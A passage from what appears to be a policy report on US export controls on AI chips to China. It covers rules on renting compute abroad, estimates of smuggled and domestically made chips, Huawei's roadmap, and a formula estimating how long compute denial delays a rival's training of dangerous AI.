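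The US government's authority to restrict the rental of computing capacity is in doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier advised that such rental was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that authority, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now argues that it already had part of this authority under its October 2023 rule, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It says this covers data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or uses more than half of the computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim that the wording covered rental all along. BIS's reading is possible for a facility built for one Chinese client, but it is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier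 advice, and Carnegie Endowment described such arrangements in May as "perfectly legal".

### What the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number, crediting TechCrunch. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

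Suppose a customer trains a model on 750 H100s at half their 8-bit peak:

750 × 1.979×10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 7.4×10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 7.4×10¹⁷ ≈ 1.35 million seconds, or about 16 days

Half the 8-bit peak is an optimistic estimate of training speed, because it equals the chip's full speed on the 16-bit numbers that many developers train with. A real run could easily take twice as long. Even so, a Chinese company could rent enough chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a month or so without triggering the main provision. That is the most compute the MIRI treaty would allow for any training run.

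The same 750 H100s would need about ten months to repeat GPT-4's original training, and more than 40 years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold keeps an unlicensed customer away from the frontier, but each year it does less to stop that customer from reaching a given level of capability. According to MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, by mid-2025 a developer could reach GPT-4's level with about 10²³ FLOP, which would take those chips a day and a half. Unless officials keep lowering the threshold, customers below it will be able to train increasingly capable models.

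Licensed sales can be far larger. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so a Chinese customer that received all 75,000 H200s that a licence reportedly allows would have a hundred times the rental threshold's computing power. At the same rate, and if the buyer could connect them all into one working cluster, those chips would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. Officials decide such applications individually, so how much compute reaches China depends on how many licences they grant as well as on the written limits.

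### How much still gets through

Before the November rule, ChinaTalk estimated the total AI compute available to Chinese companies from all sources. The estimate is based on raw arithmetic speed, so it undervalues chips like the H20 that are better at running models than at training them.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
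| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Foreign suppliers account for about two thirds of the total. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The similar results are encouraging but do not narrow the range much, and ChinaTalk claims only to be accurate within a factor of ten.

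The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. Almost half of it is H20s, and most of the rest is chips that Nvidia sold before the 2022 controls or redesigned to comply with them. The figure leaves out the H200, because ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders while licences were pending. A delivery of 75,000 H200s would raise the legal total by about a sixth.

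Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about as much compute as xAI had at the time. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro in connection with $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

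Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from the allegations by guessing what share of it had been noticed. Its central guess was 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then blended that with a second estimate of about 700,000, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their orders, to reach 660,000. Its total is higher than ChinaTalk's mostly because it assumed that smugglers moved newer and more powerful chips. Trade statistics provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons.

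Not all of this compute is useful for large training runs. Dealers sell many of the chips in batches of a few hundred, and Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware. But American law is the main obstacle to this trade, since selling these chips inside China is legal. The United States can prosecute people who send them and press other countries to do the same, but only Beijing could close the Chinese market.

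Rental is the channel whose size is least certain of the three, and it may be the largest. King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and the upper one is nearly all the capacity available to rent worldwide. She thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects rented capacity to make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to figures that Nikkei Asia published and Business Standard repeated. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, the share is already more than a third. Cloud companies know how much compute they rent to Chinese customers but have not published it.

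TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had moved some AI training offshore. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and data centres abroad. This seems a weak reason, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer needs only to send instructions and receive results. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

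If the United States refused every licence for large rentals and every operator complied, China would lose up to a million H100-equivalents, or about a third of its total, by ChinaTalk's figures. The real loss will probably be smaller, because officials may grant licences, customers below the threshold can keep renting, and the main provision covers only chips abroad. In May, the Carnegie Endowment noted that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to restrict remote use of data centres there. The November rule does not appear to change that, so a Chinese company might lose access to a data centre in Malaysia but still be able to rent one in Texas.

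The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have had reasons to leave compute rental unrestricted for so long. Rental gives American companies business and keeps Chinese developers dependent on hardware that the United States can cut off later. It also gives the US government a view of what those developers are doing, which it would lose if they switched to chips in China.

The rule can work abroad only if host governments help. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A foreign supplier can ask its customer for this information, but the government can compel every operator in the country to provide it. The US Commerce Department has warned that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

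### Whether Chinese models were trained on barred chips

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Business Standard attributed the claim to DePue's own research and included no independent confirmation or response from the companies. The claim remains unconfirmed, but it is plausible because Epoch AI's evidence shows that smuggled hardware has included Blackwell chips, and cloud companies could also rent them to Chinese customers.

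Even if DePue is right, the companies may not have broken any law. The United States bars the sale of Blackwell chips to China, but before November 2026 a Chinese developer could apparently rent them abroad legally. If the developers used smuggled chips, the United States needs better enforcement of the rules it already had, but if they rented the chips, the November rule addresses the problem, at least for large customers abroad.

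## How far Chinese chipmaking has come

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies' own chips supply about a third of China's AI compute. The United States can only make these chips harder to produce, since it cannot cut off the supply by refusing export licences or prosecuting smugglers. Most estimates of Chinese output focus on Huawei, the telecoms company that designs Ascend AI chips, because it is the largest domestic supplier.

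Until recently, many of these chips were designed in China but made largely abroad. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Washington barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020, but Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpiles of foreign parts to run out in 2026, which would leave the company far more dependent on Chinese factories.

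### Printing fine circuits with older machines

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its most advanced chips with processes in the 5 to 7 nanometre class. Such labels no longer measure any particular part of a chip, so the number of transistors per square millimetre is a better guide. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

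SMIC is behind mainly because it has no EUV machines. A DUV lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then etches the pattern into the wafer. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about fourteen times that of EUV light, so it blurs lines that are very close together. A factory without EUV therefore divides a dense pattern among several masks, each with widely spaced lines. It prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, aligns the second mask to within a few nanometres and prints the next set in the gaps.

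Each extra pass takes machine time, so the same number of machines produces fewer wafers. It can also misplace a line or introduce a defect. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about six months to finish a wafer and that packaging takes another two.

Defects do the most damage to large chips. If they fall at random, the share of chips that work is roughly

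Y = exp(−D × A)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those worked, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre processors working. Huawei's 910C contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the illustrative defect rate, about 18 percent of the larger ones would work and 35 percent of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get twice as much usable silicon from each wafer. SMIC's real yields are secret.

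The 950's smaller processors give it a lower rated speed than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that the decline may be a sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to make mass production cheaper. These explanations are nearly the same, since Huawei would have had less reason to shrink the chip if factory yields were better.

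SMIC may nevertheless be able to make more processors than China has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, instead calls advanced factory capacity China's main bottleneck in the near term. He cites a report that SMIC and other foundries aim to increase advanced output fivefold within one to two years. Huawei's product choices suggest that memory is scarcer. In 2026 it is fitting about half its chips with slower, more plentiful memory, which would make little sense if processors were the scarcer part.

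### Memory

Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before American controls took effect. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace those supplies. It tested a type called HBM3 in 2025 and planned to start producing it in 2026, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the leaders.

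CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that it devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has also announced two memory designs, HiBL for the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ for the faster 950DT, but has not disclosed who makes them. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's low bandwidth, and from a photograph said to show the chip, that HiBL is closer to ordinary low-power memory than to HBM. Such memory suits the 950PR because the chip is designed to process a user's prompt before a model starts to answer, which depends more on computing speed than on memory bandwidth.

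The shortage has raised prices. CNews, citing a Reuters report from September 2026, writes that prices for Chinese AI chips had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months and that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. At the new price, and with Nvidia's price unchanged, the B300 offers about six times as much. Some Chinese companies also buy foreign HBM on the grey market, which raises their costs further.

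### Chinese lithography machines

China's toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. The finest DUV work requires immersion machines, which sharpen the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. SMIC had begun testing the first Chinese immersion machine by April 2026, according to Chan. Its maker, Shanghai Yuliangsheng, has links to Huawei.

In November 2026, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, another Chinese toolmaker, showed a model of its next dry lithography machine, which works without the film of water that immersion machines use. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the company claims that its machines have helped factories process more than 10 million wafers and are available over 92 percent of the time. Even if those claims are accurate, dry machines cannot replace immersion machines. They print a chip's coarser layers, which can free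 immersion machines for the finer layers.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but a prototype is far from a tool that can reliably print thousands of wafers a week. Chan expects commercial use to be years away, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

Huawei therefore plans to gain density by stacking processors vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and reports a 54 percent rise in transistor density for its 2026 model. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, while TSMC aims to put such a process into production by 2029. Stacking lowers yields because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only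 about 1 percent of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre processors would work.

### The Ascend roadmap and its clusters

Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The table gives the chips' speed on 8-bit numbers as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. It uses Huawei's announced specifications, as reported by Epoch AI for the 950DT and by ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) for the later chips.

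| Chip | Planned release | Speed compared with an H100 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 3.6 | 38.4 TB/s |

The 960DT's early launch may add little to China's total compute while memory is scarce. The chip has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but also uses twice the memory (288 gigabytes versus 144), so a given supply of memory supports about the same amount of computing with either chip.

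Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, described this strategy in September 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. The Huawei system reaches about 300 quadrillion operations per second but draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China can probably supply the extra power, since McGuire judges that it generates at least as much electricity as the United States.

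In Nvidia's system and the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can exchange data with the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this for the 8,192 chips in its new, larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, so chips in distant racks share connections that can become congested. Software has to assign work so that the chips exchanging the most data are close together. Epoch AI thinks this could work well for some models, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge whether it does.

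Some of these clusters are already in use. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed over 1,000 Ascend 910C systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, those systems would contain at least 384,000 chips. DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Their combined rated computing power would be slightly higher than that of the 75,000 H200s that a US licence reportedly allows one Chinese customer to buy.

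### Annual output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire started from the highest public estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 and assumed rapid growth. He then doubled every figure to test whether his conclusion still held. Epoch AI based its estimate on memory supply. For 2026 it expects 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with non-HBM memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents.

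McGuire counts chips, so the table converts his figures to H100-equivalents, at 0.79 for each 910C and 0.5 for each 950. These rates reproduce Epoch AI's total for 2026. The lower and upper figures in his rows are his median and high cases.

| Year | Author and basis | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output in the same estimate | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | McGuire, public chip counts | 320,000 to 630,000 | 4.5 million chips | Under 3 to 5% |
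| 2026 | McGuire, assumed growth | 650,000 to 1.3 million | 6.75 million chips | 2 to 4% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, all memory sources | 880,000 | 23 million H100-equivalents | Under 4% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 23 million H100-equivalents | About 0.5% |
| 2027 | McGuire, assumed growth | 1 to 2 million | 10.1 million chips | 1 to 2% |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million H100-equivalents | About 1% |
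| 2030 | Epoch AI, optimistic Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 2028 level, held constant | 12 to 18% |

The last row assumes that China's memory industry grows faster than analysts expect and that Nvidia stops growing after 2028, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower share for 2026, under 1 percent, because it counts only Huawei's 750,000 newest chips and compares them with the output of all its US competitors.

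Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's volume before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half alone, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). McGuire's high case for 2025, 800,000 chips, was meant to be far above any reported figure, but Epoch AI now estimates the same number. Much of the error came from the foreign stockpile, and that source of error will disappear once the stockpile is gone. IDC counted 572,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, slightly behind the pace needed to reach Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

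The table also leaves out other Chinese chip designers. In IDC's data, Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together had 19 percent of the Chinese market, compared with Huawei's 28 percent. China's total output is therefore well above Huawei's, but not by enough to change the comparison with Nvidia.

### Huawei's own claims

Xu claimed in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, ServerNews reported. He conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, and Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out that he gave no sales figures. IDC's data show Nvidia still ahead in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips. But Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year while Huawei's had risen sharply, so Huawei could since have overtaken it in number of chips, though not in computing power.

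Xu says Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand at home and has no plans for large exports, though it supplies a few foreign customers. The shortage is easy to believe, because Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that the older 910C had sold out and that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. The export plans may change, since Bloomberg has reported that Huawei is exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt.

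### Training models on Chinese chips

Training a model on a new type of chip is harder than running a finished one on it. Training requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, and a fault in one can delay the rest. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. As of September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training and used more domestic chips to run the trained models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

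The clearest exception is Huawei itself. Its researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. That took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, half of GPT-4's training compute. Huawei was reporting on its own product, and the result is weak evidence about Chinese factories because many Ascend chips of that period contained TSMC processors.

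Software may now be a smaller obstacle. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, says changes in AI model design over the past 18 months have made developers less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek has also published tools that help others use Ascend chips. Epoch AI still considers Huawei's software years behind, but thinks Chinese laboratories short of other chips will find and help fix the software's faults.

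### Whether the gap is widening

McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Nvidia's lead to grow. McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap between the best chips had previously shrunk, from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold with the Ascend 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, so part of that progress did not come from Chinese chipmaking.

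Huawei's total output depends heavily on foreign memory. With all its memory sources included, Huawei makes about 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make nearly 200 times less in 2026 and about 100 times less in 2028. The output that Chinese factories can support is therefore growing faster than Nvidia's, but not fast enough to replace the foreign parts Huawei is losing. The gap in 2028 should be smaller than a hundredfold, because that figure leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with ordinary memory.

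Global Times, by contrast, argues that China's move to domestic chips has become irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Its evidence includes record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion at SMIC, which made 90.8 percent of its sales in China. These figures are weak evidence about AI processors, because SMIC attributed the unexpectedly strong growth to specialty memory, controller chips and a type of power management chip.

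Beijing's own conduct is better evidence. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for Beijing to let them into the mainland in quantity. McGuire had argued in December 2025 that Beijing was probably blocking Nvidia's weaker H20 as a ploy to get better chips. Washington then allowed the better chips, and Beijing still held them back. Beijing may be bargaining for something else, but it seems more likely that it is willing to accept a shortage now to secure customers for its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic firms will meet about 86 percent of Chinese demand by 2030.

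Step 3 of the argument depends on how much compute is in China, not on the gap with Nvidia. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028. If it could connect them all and run them at half their 8-bit peak, they would complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in twelve days. No cluster that large is likely to perform so well, and most of the chips would go to other work, but a tenth of them could finish the run in about four months.

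### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls. SMIC was founded in 2000, and in 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. Huawei launched the Ascend series in 2018, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025), two years before it lost access to TSMC.

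Chan argues that American pressure made these plans far more urgent. He says the measures against Huawei under the first Trump administration, followed by the controls of 2022 and 2023, persuaded Chinese leaders to seek self-sufficiency in the whole supply chain, not only in chip production. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic chips had 41 percent. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may eventually accelerate Chinese chipmaking.

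US export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American, but the controls on lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Huawei already sells everything it produces, so the extra customers cannot add much to its output in 2026, though they pay higher prices that can fund new factories and they help improve its software.

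The controls also steer Chinese engineers toward whatever they can still buy. The export rules don't cover most of the tools that bond one chip on top of another, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Huawei chose LogicFolding. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter.

Nobody can say how much of the growth since 2022 the controls caused, because there is no comparable case without them. ChatGPT appeared weeks after the first controls, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, so Chinese designers would have gained customers anyway. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports have had some of the same effect as Washington's controls. The American measures against Huawei also began several years before the restrictions on AI chips.

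The export controls have probably reduced China's supply of compute so far, while making that supply harder for outsiders to cut later. Without them, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and Korean memory, and it would almost certainly be making more and better chips than it does now. But China would probably have fewer lithography engineers working on its own machines and a smaller HBM programme. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, accepts that they can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC.

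## Estimating how long denial lasts

Denial stops working once a builder in the denied state has enough compute to train the dangerous system. When that happens depends on how fast the compute requirement falls and how fast the builder's supply grows, and a simple formula can combine the two. The formula and the figures derived from it are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts.

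### The crossing formula

Let F₀ be the training compute that the dangerous capability requires today, and suppose it falls by a factor of a each year. Let K₀ be the most compute that one project in the denied state can use in a single training run today, and suppose it grows by a factor of g each year. The gap today is F₀/K₀.

After one year the requirement is F₀/a and the project has K₀ × g, so the gap is smaller by a factor of a × g. It shrinks by the same factor every year after that, and denial ends when it reaches 1. The number of years, t, is therefore the number of times the gap can be divided by a × g before nothing is left of it:

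(a × g)^t = F₀/K₀

t = ln(F₀/K₀) / ln(a × g)

Suppose the compute requirement is 100 times what the project can manage and falls threefold a year, while the project's compute doubles each year. The gap then shrinks sixfold a year, to about 17 times after one year and under 3 times after two, and closes after about 2.6 years. The table adds two variations and shows the effect of doubling the initial gap.

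| Yearly fall in requirement (a) | Yearly growth in compute (g) | Years to close a 100-fold gap | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 (frozen) | 4.2 | 4.8 |

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the falling cost of a given level of performance the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, which lets the biggest spenders reach higher performance at the same time. The formula leaves out this second effect.

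### Checking it against other estimates

Scharre (2024) made a similar calculation in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He imagined a rival that could buy any number of 2020 chips but nothing newer. That rival would need over $10 billion to match a $1.5 billion frontier model of 2026, and $120 billion to match a $10 billion model of 2028, which are gaps of about 7 and 12. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, so *a* is about 2.7. If the rival can spend only what the leader originally spent, so that *g* is 1, the formula gives 1.9 and 2.5 years. Scharre himself concluded that the rival would trail by two to three years, provided that better methods stay public.

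Some of his longer projections have costs falling too fast. He has the $120 billion cost dropping to $600 million in four years and credits the whole 200-fold fall to algorithms, but his stated rate gives only about a 50-fold fall. The remaining factor of about four matches the improvement in hardware that the rival was supposed to be denied.

The formula fits recent history less well. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold gap that shrinks sixfold a year takes 15 months to close, about twice the average lag. Either Chinese developers caught up faster than that, perhaps with help from distillation, or the gap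 between individual training runs was smaller than the gap in total spending. In either case, a window calculated from total compute would be too long.

The seven-month figure is also a backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's best. The formula estimates the forward-looking gap. This gap is harder to estimate, and if nobody has built the capability yet, the follower has no stronger model to copy.

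### What tighter controls buy

In the first case, doubling the gap adds a little under five months, whether the gap grows from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000, because the time depends on the logarithm of the gap. To gain the same delay again, a government has to halve the rival's compute again.

By ChinaTalk's figures, chips rented abroad supply a little over a third of the compute available to Chinese companies. If Washington ended these rentals completely and the largest possible training run shrank in proportion, the window would lengthen by about three months. Because the window depends on the logarithm of compute, a single relaxation of controls would also shorten it less than one might expect. If a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents received the 75,000 H200s that a licence reportedly allows, it would reach the dangerous level less than four months sooner.

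Controls that slow the growth of a project's compute have an effect that accumulates. Freezing compute in the first case adds 1.6 years of delay, as much as making the gap 18 times wider. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling, the delay lengthens by six months for a 100-fold gap and by a year for a 10,000-fold gap. This favours controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which limit how many chips China can add each year, over one-off refusals to sell finished chips, though a sales ban that lasts for years also slows growth.

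China's total chip stock may take more than a year to double. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which would add about 30 percent to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. If the stock grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and the training requirement falls threefold a year, a 100-fold gap lasts 3.4 years. Adding the same number of chips every year would also make the percentage growth shrink, so a formula with a constant g would put the crossing too early. But Huawei's output using only Chinese memory should rise nearly threefold a year until 2028, from a very low base.

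Slowing the fall in the requirement would help as much as slowing growth in supply, but export officials have little control over how fast it falls, because better methods spread through published papers, openly released models and people who change jobs. Scharre notes that the requirement would fall more slowly if leading laboratories shared less or governments restricted what they release.

### How much compute one project can use

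K₀ is the compute used in one training run, and a country's total compute is a poor guide to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI found in 2025 that China's domestic chip supply was split among many developers and prone to defects, both of which make a large run harder.

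This estimate uses 10²⁷ FLOP as a round figure for K₀. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half its 8-bit peak would need about four months to do that many calculations. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would have about 80,000, so 10²⁷ FLOP is generous for a Chinese project today.

The assumption that the final run gets the whole cluster for four months, about a third of the year, is also generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At OpenAI's share, the same cluster would put only about 3×10²⁶ FLOP into its final run, which adds eight months to the window. These are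 shares of spending, and experiments often use chips less efficiently, so the final run's share of actual calculations may be higher.

A follower might need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for the leader. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

The denied state's government can also raise K₀ by pooling chips already in the country. In a scenario discussed in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China holds 15 percent of the world's AI compute and puts two thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national project. The same page puts DeepSeek's share at barely 1 percent. A tenfold increase would shorten the window by 15 months in the first case, five times what Washington would gain by closing the whole rental channel. The real increase would be smaller because connecting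 that many scattered chips into one working cluster would be very hard, but export rules could not stop Beijing from pooling its chips.

### Rates that change

The formula treats a and g as constant, but either can change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that improving algorithms is largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI might automate fairly early. If the requirement falls threefold in the first year and tenfold each year after that, while the project's compute doubles annually, the 100-fold gap closes in 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

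Whether automated researchers help the denied state reach AGI sooner depends on who has them. If only the leader has them and keeps the results private, the training requirement falls faster for the leader alone. The rival's requirement keeps falling at the old rate until the methods leak or it gets similar systems.

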